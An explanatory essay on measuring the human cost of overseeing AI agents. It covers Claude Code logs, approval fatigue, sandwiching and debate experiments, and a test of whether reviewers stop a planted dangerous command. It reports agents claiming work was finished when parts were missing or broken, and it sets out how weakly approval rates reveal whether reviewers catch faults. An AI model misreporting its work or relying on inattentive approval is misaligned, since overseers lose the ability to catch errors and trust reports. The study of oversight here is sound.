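# Measuring the human cost of overseeing AI agents

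## What overseeing an AI agent asks of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input. Its overseer is the person who instructs it, checks or approves its work and corrects it. Much of the research on overseers concerns software developers, whose coding agents keep detailed logs. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person gave about four prompts. On average, each prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 2,400 words of output. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so overseers mostly have to judge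 work whose details the agent decided.

### An hour with a coding agent

An imaginary developer looks after the invoicing software of an online shop. She wants the software to round sales tax once per invoice instead of once per item, and she gives the job to Claude Code. She spends six minutes working out what she wants and typing about 90 words, including a warning to leave old invoices alone. She watches the agent work for a minute, then goes back to a report she owes her manager. At minute 14 the agent requests permission to run a command that rebuilds the test database. She stops mid-sentence, reads the command, approves it and looks for her place in the report. The agent finishes at minute 24, but she does not notice until minute 30.

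The agent reports in its summary that the change is complete. She opens the six files it altered, compares them with the tax rule, finds that the code still rounds refunds the old way, and types a 15-word correction. By minute 52 she has a corrected version and the tests pass. She spends the last eight minutes deciding whether this version is good enough, then accepts it.

Her first wait is longer than most. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, according to an Anthropic measurement quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. An overseer may sit and watch during waits that short, in which case they take up her time too.

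Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists what an organisation can choose to log. Set against that list, the hour looks like this:

| Minutes | What the developer does | What the log can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Works out what she wants and writes the instruction | The time and length of the prompt |
| 6–14 | Watches briefly, then works on her report | The agent's actions and running time |
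| 14–16 | Reads the request and approves it | The approval and, with optional tracing, the length of the wait |
| 16–30 | Finds her place and carries on with the report | The agent's actions until minute 24, and nothing about her |
| 30–52 | Reads six files, checks the tax rule, asks for a correction | The second prompt, the agent's new edits and perhaps some of the reading |
| 52–60 | Decides whether to trust the result | A commit (a saved version of the code), if she makes it through Claude Code |

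An interaction count, a tally of visible exchanges, would record about 105 typed words, two prompts and one approval for this hour. The acceptance rate, the share of the agent's proposals or requests that the overseer approves, would be 100%. But the log can include approvals she didn't give. If her settings let the agent edit files without asking, Claude Code logs each automatic permission as an "accept" and notes in a separate field that it came from the configuration. If the first version took six edits and one command, the log would contain seven acceptances by the time she began to read, only one of which she had made herself.

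Durations are harder to recover. The optional tracing records how long a request waited for an answer, but the person may have spent that time reading carefully or away from the desk. A separate counter tracks active time, excluding idle periods. Anthropic says it covers typing and reading, but the user's share is based on keyboard interactions, so a developer who reads changed files in a separate editor probably adds little to it.

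*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) coded recordings of developers working with agents. It reports activities that take time, such as monitoring the agent or reviewing its output, as percentages of the session, and it counts momentary actions, such as approving a request or undoing a step. The study never combines the two measures, because "an event count is not a duration". Even a full recording doesn't show why a developer was looking at the code on her screen.

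Much of the difficulty of overseeing an agent lies in reading its work. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers rated reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Yet 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Agents may remove a lot of easy work and leave a smaller amount of hard work, which could explain both findings.

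Measuring a single hour is also arbitrary, because oversight can start before that hour and continue after it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan its task, and continue through verification. Choosing the setting that let the agent edit files freely was part of that oversight. The developer may have chosen it weeks earlier, and it affected every count in the log.

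### What makes oversight effective

Not everything the developer did during the hour protected the shop from a bad change. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight by its purpose. A person monitors AI-supported tasks and intervenes in them, typically while the system runs, to sufficiently mitigate risks. Mitigating a risk here means detecting errors, malfunctions or inadequate outputs. The definition came out of a week-long seminar in 2025, where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers concluded that effective oversight depends on four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

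*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) set out these conditions earlier. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The developer knew enough because she knew the tax rule and could read the code. With only the agent's summary, she would have missed the refunds. Causal power means being able to make a real difference. It rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A "reject" button that appeared only after the agent had sent the invoices would be another.

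Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, an overseer with fitting intentions wants to avert the risk. Employers can unintentionally undermine those intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from the same seminar.

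Any of these conditions can fail without changing the log, which records the same approval whether the person understood the change or wasn't paying attention. Gaube and colleagues propose assessing oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is a sound standard, but a single session is rarely enough to apply it. If the agent makes no mistakes, careful and careless oversight lead to the same result, so they can be distinguished only when the work contains a fault.

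### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

As AI systems improve, epistemic access is the condition that most obviously becomes harder to meet. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided or in the time they have. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the goal as reliable supervision, such as labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. One proposed method is debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question and a human judge uses the arguments to choose an answer.

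Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can check the system's work, there is no way to tell whether the supervision was any good. Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround she called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements the more capable group would have made.

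Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design and illustrated it with medical advice. In their example, a language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a good deal of outdated or false material. People with no medical training try to get it to give only appropriate advice. They may question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not consult clinicians or the medical literature. This stage, which Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop, ends when the participants are convinced that they have succeeded. Clinicians examine the result only after this loop ends. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and repeat the exercise. They ultimately want a method that non-experts can rely on at the first attempt, without an expert to check their work.

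The design depends on experts who are still better than the model, and they get harder to find as models improve. Cotra expected that methods that had worked across many sandwiched tasks would probably keep working once models overtook the best humans, though she presented this as a starting assumption.

A sandwiching experiment measures the quality of the result. The inner loop lasts until the non-experts are satisfied, and the design does not require anyone to record how long they took or how hard they worked. Two methods that led to equally good medical advice would score the same, even if one took an afternoon and the other a month. Bowman and colleagues did limit time in one task of their own trial, giving participants five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that participants would need the model's help.

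### Why cost belongs in the definition

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that the more central use of scalable oversight is for an AI system that takes a great many actions, any one of which a human could eventually understand, but only by spending far more time on it than anyone has. People usually picture a system whose actions are too subtle for any human to understand. For Shlegeris, the point of an oversight method is to improve the trade-off between the quality of oversight and the human time it takes.

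Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of the faults in a change in ten minutes and 80% in forty. A new method that let her catch 80% in ten minutes, or 60% in four, would be an improvement. A method that let her catch 80% in forty minutes would not, even if 80% looked good in a results table, because she can already do that alone. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring both the share of faults she catches and the time she takes.

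The argument depends on what Shlegeris calls the per-action oversight budget, the amount of human labour available for checking each thing the AI system does. Anthropic's averages of four turns per session and ten actions per turn give 40 actions, so spending two minutes checking each would take 80 minutes. Shlegeris thinks that the first AI systems able to transform society may not be much cleverer than people. He finds it implausible that a project could fail to understand a dangerous action if it spent its whole budget on that one action, but quite plausible that it would miss the action on an ordinary per-action budget. He grants that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that no budget would be enough.

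He also distinguishes two ways in which oversight can be too slow. It may have low throughput, so that a fixed budget covers too few checks, or high latency, so that each answer arrives too late. For someone overseeing an agent, high throughput and low latency conflict. A developer who answers every request at once keeps latency low but interrupts whatever else she was doing.

One reader of the post asked what it would mean to understand a single left turn by a maze-solving AI, since the turn hardly makes sense apart from the whole route. The reply was that people need to break the work into steps with a definite purpose and judge how well each step serves it. The case for measuring cost still holds, but the figures depend on what is counted as a unit. For example, forty actions might amount to five meaningful steps, in which case the cost per action would be a poor guide to the cost per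 judgement.

### The costs to keep apart

Human time is the cost that Shlegeris names, and it is the easiest to put a number on. It is only part of what the developer spent during her hour. At least five costs need separate treatment, because a change that lowers one can raise another:

- Time spent on instructing the agent, waiting for it with nothing else to do, answering its requests, and reading and correcting its work.
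- Cognitive load, which is the part of a person's workload that falls on attention, working memory and reasoning. Twenty minutes with unfamiliar code can take more out of someone than an hour of routine work.
- Attention lost to switching. The developer needed a moment to find her place in the report after she approved the command. Researchers call the time between the end of an interruption and the first useful step back in the earlier task the resumption lag. Langer and colleagues note the same problem for people who supervise autonomous vehicles remotely, whose other work suffers from forced task switches.
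- Faults missed, meaning anything wrong that the overseer lets through.
- Effects that build up over weeks. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can wear away the expertise that overseeing it requires, and 65% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Short studies cannot see this happen. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which built a framework for supervising coding agents from sessions of about 40 minutes, lists that short window among its limitations.

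Missed faults are part of the human cost of oversight, even though Shlegeris's trade-off counts them against quality, because an overseer can save time and effort by not checking the work. If the developer had accepted the first version at minute 30 without opening a file, she would have saved half an hour and most of the mental effort, and her acceptance rate would still have been 100%. The shop would have kept rounding refunds the wrong way until a customer or a tax inspector noticed, and somebody would then have had to find the error and reissue the paperwork. If a study measured only her time and tiredness, this outcome would score better than what she actually did.

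Rejecting everything takes as little effort as approving everything. It stops every fault but also blocks all sound work, so a measure of misses needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms (rejecting or querying work that was correct). An unread approval is not always a failure. Langer and colleagues ask only that oversight mitigate risk sufficiently, and a developer who approves a change to a button's colour without reading it may be saving her attention for the code that calculates tax.

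## What oversight experiments count

Some scalable oversight methods are explicitly intended to save people effort, so experiments on them should show how researchers measure that effort. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) propose one such method for people who want a coding agent to build software that they could neither specify in detail nor check. The researchers argue that these users are held back by a lack of expertise and by the time and mental effort it takes to say precisely what they want. The method replaces open-ended chat with a long series of multiple-choice questions, which the user answers before the agent writes any code.

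### A tree of closed questions

The user starts with a short request, such as one for a Spanish-language news website aimed at readers in Peru, and a language model turns it into a tree of topics. The five main branches match the sections of a product requirements document, the specification that a software team writes before building. These sections are product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience. The model goes through the topics at the ends of the branches one by one and asks the user to pick or rank options for each. Users can also answer "DontCare" if a matter doesn't concern them, or "DontKnow" if they don't understand it.

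After each topic, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. In the news example, it deleted a planned topic on market analysis once the user had decided who the readers were. When no topics remain, a model writes the requirements document.

The test followed the sandwiching design. Zhou and colleagues drew up 37 cases from real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a requirements document to represent what the user really wanted. The alignment score, assigned by another language model, is the share of that document's requirements that reappear in the document written after the interview.

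| Model that wrote the document | No questions asked | Free-form chat | Tree of closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract comes from the bottom row and compares the tree with free-form chat, 0.554 against 0.359. But Gemini's own coding tool scored 0.464 from the initial request alone, so the gain over asking the user nothing was 19%. With Claude it was under 4%. The baseline matters for measuring human effort because typing one request takes almost none, while the tree leads the user through every topic. Whether the gain of two points in a hundred with Claude justifies an interview depends on how long and tiring the interview is.

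Multiple-choice questions also account for the smaller part of the gain. With GPT-5, they raised the score on the core functions section from 0.576 to 0.623, and letting a model revise the tree as answers came in raised it to 0.740. AI judging may overstate the method's benefit. When Claude Code built websites from the documents, an AI judge scored the sites at 0.656 for documents made with the tree and 0.338 for those made without questions. Human judges, who saw only the sites that could be deployed, scored them at 0.520 and 0.453 respectively.

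### Fewer turns, read as efficiency

Zhou and colleagues went on to train the interviewing model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns a higher numerical reward. One of their rewards depends only on the user's answers:

reward = −(number of "DontCare" answers ÷ number of answers)

If a user answers "DontCare" to three questions out of ten, the reward is −0.3. Training with this reward raised the average alignment score slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding rewards based on the expert's view of the document raised it to 0.559. The number of turns fell during training, both in total and per topic, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as improved efficiency.

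Nearly all these results come from a simulated user. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played an entrepreneur with a high-school grasp of technology. It had the whole hidden document in its instructions and had to answer "DontCare" to any question the document did not cover. In this simulation, the share of "DontCare" answers therefore measures how often the interviewer strays outside the document, and reducing it should raise the score almost by construction. A real person might answer "DontCare" because she is tired of questions or would rather leave the matter to someone competent. Penalising that answer would push the interviewer towards questions she answers in some other way, including questions with an easy default.

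To validate the simulator, Zhou and colleagues gave human annotators 272 unfinished dialogues and asked them to supply the next answer. Agreement was 0.722 between the annotators and 0.677 between the simulator and the annotators. That is a decent match for single answers, but it doesn't show how a person answers the fortieth question of an interview. Unlike a simulated user, she may be tired or have other work waiting by then, and may have stopped reading the options closely.

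The paper and its appendices report no measure of time, workload or fatigue for either simulated or real users. The paper argues that the questions are a low burden because comparing options is easier than writing a specification. This is plausible for any one question, but Zhou and colleagues also write that the tree can grow indefinitely "as long as the user's cognitive load permits", and they do not test where that limit lies. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, again calls the feedback "low-burden".

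They suggest that a better interface could make the method even more efficient, because users could click on an option instead of typing. That would save very little of the work. In the news example, the interviewer asks whether the site should invest mainly in data journalism, investigations, expert commentary or comparisons between countries. The recorded answer is the letter A, with a confidence of 0.9. A real publisher might spend weeks on that decision, since it determines whom to hire.

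### One person and ten cases

For their study with a real user, Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert to work through 10 cases with GPT-5. The alignment score rose as the interviews went on, and the user reported that the system allowed detailed and in-depth control.

One of the published exchanges concerns a tool that checks how fast a website loads and sends alerts when it is slow. The model opened with three questions at once. Among its possible definitions of "slow" was the time to first byte, which is how long a server takes to begin its reply. The person answered that they didn't understand. The model then simplified its questions, marked one option in each as recommended, and told the person to reply "use recommended" if unsure. The second round went as follows:

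| Question | Options | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting style | Quiet; balanced (recommended); sensitive | Recommended |
| Definition of "slow" | When the main content appears; when the server first replies; not sure, so the system decides (recommended) | Recommended |
| Coverage | Basic global; mainland China plus mobile and weak networks (recommended); only countries the user lists | Global coverage |

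The third answer looks like a decision, because the person rejected the recommendation. In the other two, the person may have agreed, not understood or just wanted to move on, and the recommended option for the definition of "slow" began with "not sure". The model had also asked for a confidence rating with each answer, but the published reply contains none. The "DontCare" reward would still treat all three answers as equally good.

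The exchange also shows that a turn has no fixed size. In two turns, the person faced six questions with 21 options in total. An interviewer that put more questions in each message would need fewer turns but could give the user more to read.

### Turns, words and minutes in other experiments

Other researchers have tested oversight methods with more people and counted different things. Bowman and colleagues had people ask an unreliable AI assistant about exam questions and short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge debates about stories they had not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used debates about COVID-19, with judges of either mainstream or sceptical views. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked people to check a model's answers on law, medicine and the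 invented language Lojban.

| Experiment | Figures on human effort | Measures of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 10.9 turns and 2.0 restarts per exam question; 6.3 turns and 0.1 restarts per story question, with a five-minute limit | Accuracy, confidence |
| Michael and colleagues | Length of session, amount of quoted text, number of rounds | Accuracy, calibration |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Sessions per judge: 6.6 with one adviser, 8.8 debates | Accuracy, confidence, changes of belief |
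| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Median of about 7 minutes per question | Accuracy, probability given to each answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | About 20 minutes of research per question, set by the instructions | Accuracy, probability given to each answer |

A high number of turns isn't necessarily a sign of careful checking, although the experiment by Bowman and colleagues could suggest that extra turns improve accuracy. People working with the assistant answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 57% for the people alone and 57% for the assistant when asked directly. The participants described cross-examining the assistant, for instance by asking it about each possible answer in a separate conversation.

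When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found the opposite pattern. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer averaged 4.52 turns of their own, and people who ended up wrong averaged 5.60. In a replication the gap was wider, 3.61 against 5.80. On the story questions the number of turns made no difference. In the version published in 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, they suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy does better than the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops being useful oversight once the model knows nearly everything the person does.

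The reanalysis undermines the turn count as a measure of diligence, since a short conversation may come from someone who knew the answer or from someone who took the assistant's word for it. It doesn't show that talking to the assistant made people's answers worse, because hard questions probably led to both long conversations and wrong answers. The reported number of turns also differs between analyses. The averages from Bowman and colleagues are more than twice the reanalysis's count of human turns for the exam questions, but only about 1.4 times the count for the stories.

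Length is a better measure in the debate experiment. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges were correct in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text from the story, so they describe debate as more efficient. The comparison is reasonable because both formats allowed the same maximum amount of argument per round, and the judges came from one pool of 19 people answering the same kind of question.

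They also charged judges for length. A judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. At this price, an extra round pays for itself if it raises her probability for the correct answer from 80% to about 83%. Here, unusually, the cost of reading on affects what the judge does. But the researchers chose the price, partly to stop the debaters from gradually revealing the whole story, so it doesn't show how demanding a round was. Short sessions also had a drawback. In 33% of the mistaken judgements, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or straight after changing her mind. Each of these sessions brought the average length down.

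Confidence can distort a count in the same way. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views who started out wrong and stayed wrong became 20.0% more confident after hearing one adviser and 9.9% more confident after a debate. Participants in a sandwiching experiment decide for themselves when to stop, so they would stop sooner with a method that made them overconfident, and the method would appear to take less human effort.

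Time spent seems a more direct measure of effort, but experimenters often control it. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged under two minutes per question. In the second, they asked 106 freelancers to spend around 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, or about 16 hours per person. Some had to keep searching until the time ran out, even if they had already reached a conclusion. The freelancers answered 74% of the questions correctly, or 73% with research suggestions from the model. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so someone who approved every answer without reading it would have done at least as well. Doing the research also made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

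Their first study also contains something close to an acceptance rate. After talking to the model, people raised the probability they assigned to its original answer from 53% to 81% on average. That figure alone could reflect sensible trust or blind deference. Recchia and colleagues could say more because they knew which answers were wrong, which is usually not known when an acceptance rate comes from a deployed product. Measured in log odds, people moved towards a correct answer by 1.51 and towards an incorrect one by 0.80, so they had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

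### Two attempts at a better cost measure

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to measure the cost of an interaction as carefully as its result. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, define it as

cost = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

The formula counts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The user's tokens represent the effort of writing. The agent's tokens represent the effort of reading and count half, because people usually read faster than they write. Imai and colleagues applied the formula to 184 sessions in which people and an agent planned trips, analysed tables or wrote up related research, and to 42 sessions in which people made charts with a chatbot. Among travel plans with the top quality rating, the totals ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference that a success rate would not show.

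More interaction went with better results in some tasks and worse results in others. The rank correlation between cost and quality, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones, was +0.55 for write-ups of related research and −0.48 for charts. Long exchanges often added substance to the write-ups, but with charts they more often meant that something had gone wrong. Imai and colleagues therefore compare sessions only within a task. They measure each session's quality and cost in standard deviations from the task's average, then subtract cost from quality.

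Asking users for their opinion could not replace measuring the burden of oversight. Among agent sessions of similar quality, people were less satisfied when the burden was higher (a correlation of −0.24). But among people making charts, those with a higher burden were more confident in the result (+0.41), perhaps because they had put more into it.

Imai and colleagues also conclude that agents should ask their clarifying questions early, an idea that Zhou and colleagues take to its limit. The evidence from Imai and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Probing questions made up 44% of agents' turns in the most productive quarter of sessions and 27% in the least productive quarter, but both quarters averaged 1.81 such questions per session, so the higher share reflects shorter sessions. Users corrected the agent more often in the least productive sessions, 0.83 times against 0.22, but they also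 had more turns in which to do so.

The formula can be applied to the developer with the invoicing software by counting words instead of tokens. Her 105 typed words count in full, and the agent's output, about 4,800 words at Anthropic's average, counts half. Her cost is 105 + 2,400 = 2,505, and about 96% of it comes from text she may not have read. If she had accepted the first version without opening a file, the cost would have fallen by almost half, and the faulty refunds would have gone through. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not directly capture cognitive load, attention, or the effort of judging whether an answer is correct.

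In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI agent could stand in for human testers of terminal programs, which run in a text window and take commands from the keyboard. They distinguished interpretation cost, the effort of working out the next step, from operation cost, the number of keys pressed. This division goes back to the keystroke-level model of 1980, which predicts how long a skilled user needs for a task by adding up the times for key presses, mental pauses and other elementary steps. As a proxy for interpretation cost, Hu and colleagues timed people from the first screen to submission and counted the agent's reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working out what to do.

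Six experienced programmers and an agent attempted 84 tasks in 15 programs. The people succeeded in 76% of first attempts and the agent in 83%, but they did not reliably succeed at the same tasks. The rank correlation for completion was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Human and agent effort correlated more strongly. Tasks that took people longer tended to take the agent more reasoning (0.62, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.75), and tasks that needed more key presses from people tended to need more from the agent (0.77).

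Measuring each kind of effort separately is useful because one can fall while another rises. Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write new versions of the 15 programs. In one test configuration, the agent averaged 27.6 key presses with Codex's versions, compared with 32.5 with the originals. But it used about 21,500 reasoning tokens instead of 15,000, and its success rate fell from 84% to 72%. If the study had counted only key presses, the new versions would have looked more efficient. An interviewing model that asks fewer but harder questions could also look more efficient if only the number of questions were counted.

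However, interpretation cost is still a rough measure of mental work. The human figure includes typing time, and Hu and colleagues state that it "does not isolate cognitive effort". Their six participants' average times ranged from 32 to 206 seconds per task, so a ranking of tasks by difficulty is a poor guide to the load on any one person. Software could also check whether each task was finished, so participants didn't have to decide whether someone else's work was right, which is an overseer's hardest job.

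### When a count is good enough

Counts take almost no effort to collect, and two researchers who apply the same rule to the same log will get the same number. Researchers also don't have to interrupt participants to ask how hard they are working. Counts work in simulation too, which matters for a method like that of Zhou and colleagues, because training an interviewer by reinforcement learning takes far more conversations than a few hired users could hold. Large differences in counts are informative even without knowing the right weight for reading. For example, a travel plan that took 60,000 tokens almost certainly required more effort from its user than one that took 900.

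A count is most trustworthy when the interface, the task and the content of each unit stay the same. The debate experiment comes close, since the rules capped the text in a round. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that comparisons of their agent's costs should stay within one configuration, because the tasks ranked in much the same order by cost across five configurations but the absolute numbers shifted. The fall in turns that Zhou and colleagues report meets only part of this standard. The task and the format stayed the same, but training changed the questions, and a turn late in training may have taken the user more effort than one at the start.

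A small study with people could show how far to trust a count of turns. Researchers could time a dozen users working through complete interviews from before and after training, then check whether fewer turns took fewer minutes and whether answers became careless towards the end. The simulation could also supply a rough measure of difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning before it answers, and the terminal study suggests that the amount of reasoning loosely tracks how long a task takes a person. Recording that amount for each question might reveal an interviewer that asks fewer but harder questions, though it would not detect a user who has stopped reading and answers "recommended" to everything.

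## What records from deployed agents show

Companies that sell AI agents can observe far more oversight than any experiment could. Their logs cover millions of sessions in which people had real work to finish and something to lose if it went wrong. But a log records only what happens inside the product, as in the invoicing example. Researchers can calculate an acceptance rate from almost any of these logs, and they were already using that measure for an earlier kind of coding tool.

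### Acceptance as a sign of usefulness

Code completion tools, such as the original GitHub Copilot, suggest code as a programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion or types something else to reject it. Most longer pieces of code can be written in many acceptable ways, so the suggestions are hard to score without a user. Some researchers therefore counted how often users accepted suggestions, assuming that a tool was more useful if it contributed more code. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) noted in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* that this assumption was not obviously valid. They worked at GitHub and could compare its logs with users' opinions.

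Ziegler and colleagues matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with four weeks of logs. Each user's productivity score was their average agreement with 12 statements about their work, including one that Copilot made them more productive. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Of all the measures in the logs, the acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.24. The researchers also checked whether accepted code survived unchanged for up to ten minutes, since a programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion wastes time reading and deleting it. Survival predicted the score less well than acceptance did.

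The result is some evidence that acceptance rates measure usefulness, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rates for coarse monitoring and found that adding other measures predicted the scores better. The scores also reflect how productive people felt, so a programmer who accepted code without reading it might report high productivity until the bugs appeared.

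Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what programmers did between logged events, such as the appearance or acceptance of a Copilot suggestion. They gave 21 programmers a coding task of up to 20 minutes with Copilot, then had them watch a recording of their screen. A tool split the recording at each logged event, and the programmers labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, including thinking about new code and checking a suggestion.

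The programmers Mozannar and colleagues studied accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions. They spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. With the time spent prompting for suggestions, waiting for them, editing them and setting them aside to think about later, dealing with Copilot took up 51.5% of the average session, nearly double the estimate from existing measures.

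Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion. Sometimes they accepted it to read it with the editor's usual colour highlighting. At other times Copilot was offering code one line at a time, and they wanted to see the whole before judging any of it. They had a 53% chance of later editing a suggestion if they accepted it before checking it properly, compared with 18% if they had checked it first.

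The study had only 21 participants, 11 of whom had never used Copilot, and all 21 labelled their thoughts from memory, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The same gap between accepting and checking work occurs with agents. The developer with the invoicing software let the agent edit files automatically and read the edits only after it had finished.

Inattention also tends to lower the acceptance rate of a completion tool and raise that of an agent. A programmer who ignores Copilot's suggestions and keeps typing is logged as rejecting them. An agent that asks for permission has to wait for an answer, and approving is the quickest way to get it moving again.

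### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Two reviewers each see all of them, and each rejects 30.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 18 | 2 |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 18 |
| Sound requests rejected | 12 | 28 |
| Sound requests approved | 968 | 952 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |

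Reviewer A stops 90% of the harmful requests and Reviewer B stops 10%. Rejecting 30 requests at random would stop 0.6 harmful ones on average, so Reviewer B is only slightly better than chance. B also rejects more than twice as many harmless requests as A. The two reviewers look the same in a log that records only approvals and rejections.

The reason is that one number depends on three unknowns:

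share rejected = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, h is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of sound requests that she rejects. In the example, 0.03 = 0.02h + 0.98f. Harmful requests are so rare that h can rise from 10% to 90% while f falls by only 1.6 percentage points. Researchers need both h and f to calculate a reviewer's sensitivity (her ability to tell faulty work from sound work), and they can't get either from the acceptance rate alone.

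The approval rate does limit how many harmful requests a reviewer can stop, because she can't stop more than she rejects. If she approved 99% of the 1,000 requests, she would reject only ten, so at least ten of the 20 harmful ones would get through. But calculating this minimum requires knowing how many requests were harmful.

The approval rate also depends on the agent. If a better agent made only two harmful requests in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests, but so might a reviewer who had almost stopped reading. The agent can improve while the reviewer becomes less careful, since people have little reason to keep checking an agent that is nearly always right.

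### Approvals in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users were approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The share of requests that users rejected fell from 7% to 3% in about five months, which could mean that the agent had improved or that its users had become less careful. The mix of users and the requests they received may also have changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving certain commands in advance. If such rules mostly remove routine requests, the remaining ones should be riskier, and a careful reviewer would reject a larger share of them. Anthropic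 did not publish how it calculated the 7% or the 3%, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that reviewing individual commands has become habitual, while granting that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The difference does show that people will push back on some requests within the same product. A plan comes before the work starts and concerns what to do, which people mostly decide for themselves. But neither rate measures how many errors users catch, and someone may reject a sound plan because she has thought of something she would prefer.

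### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study of how often people stop a harmful request. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran.

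Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. A reviewer who performed at that level would stop two or three of the 20 harmful requests in the example, much like Reviewer B. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3% at which ordinary users reject permission prompts of all kinds. This comparison is loose, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers raised false alarms by rejecting harmless prompts.

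The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the test does not isolate fatigue from other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how the study determined when the command appeared or how many testers had reached 50 prompts by then. Testers who got that far may have been clicking quickly from the start.

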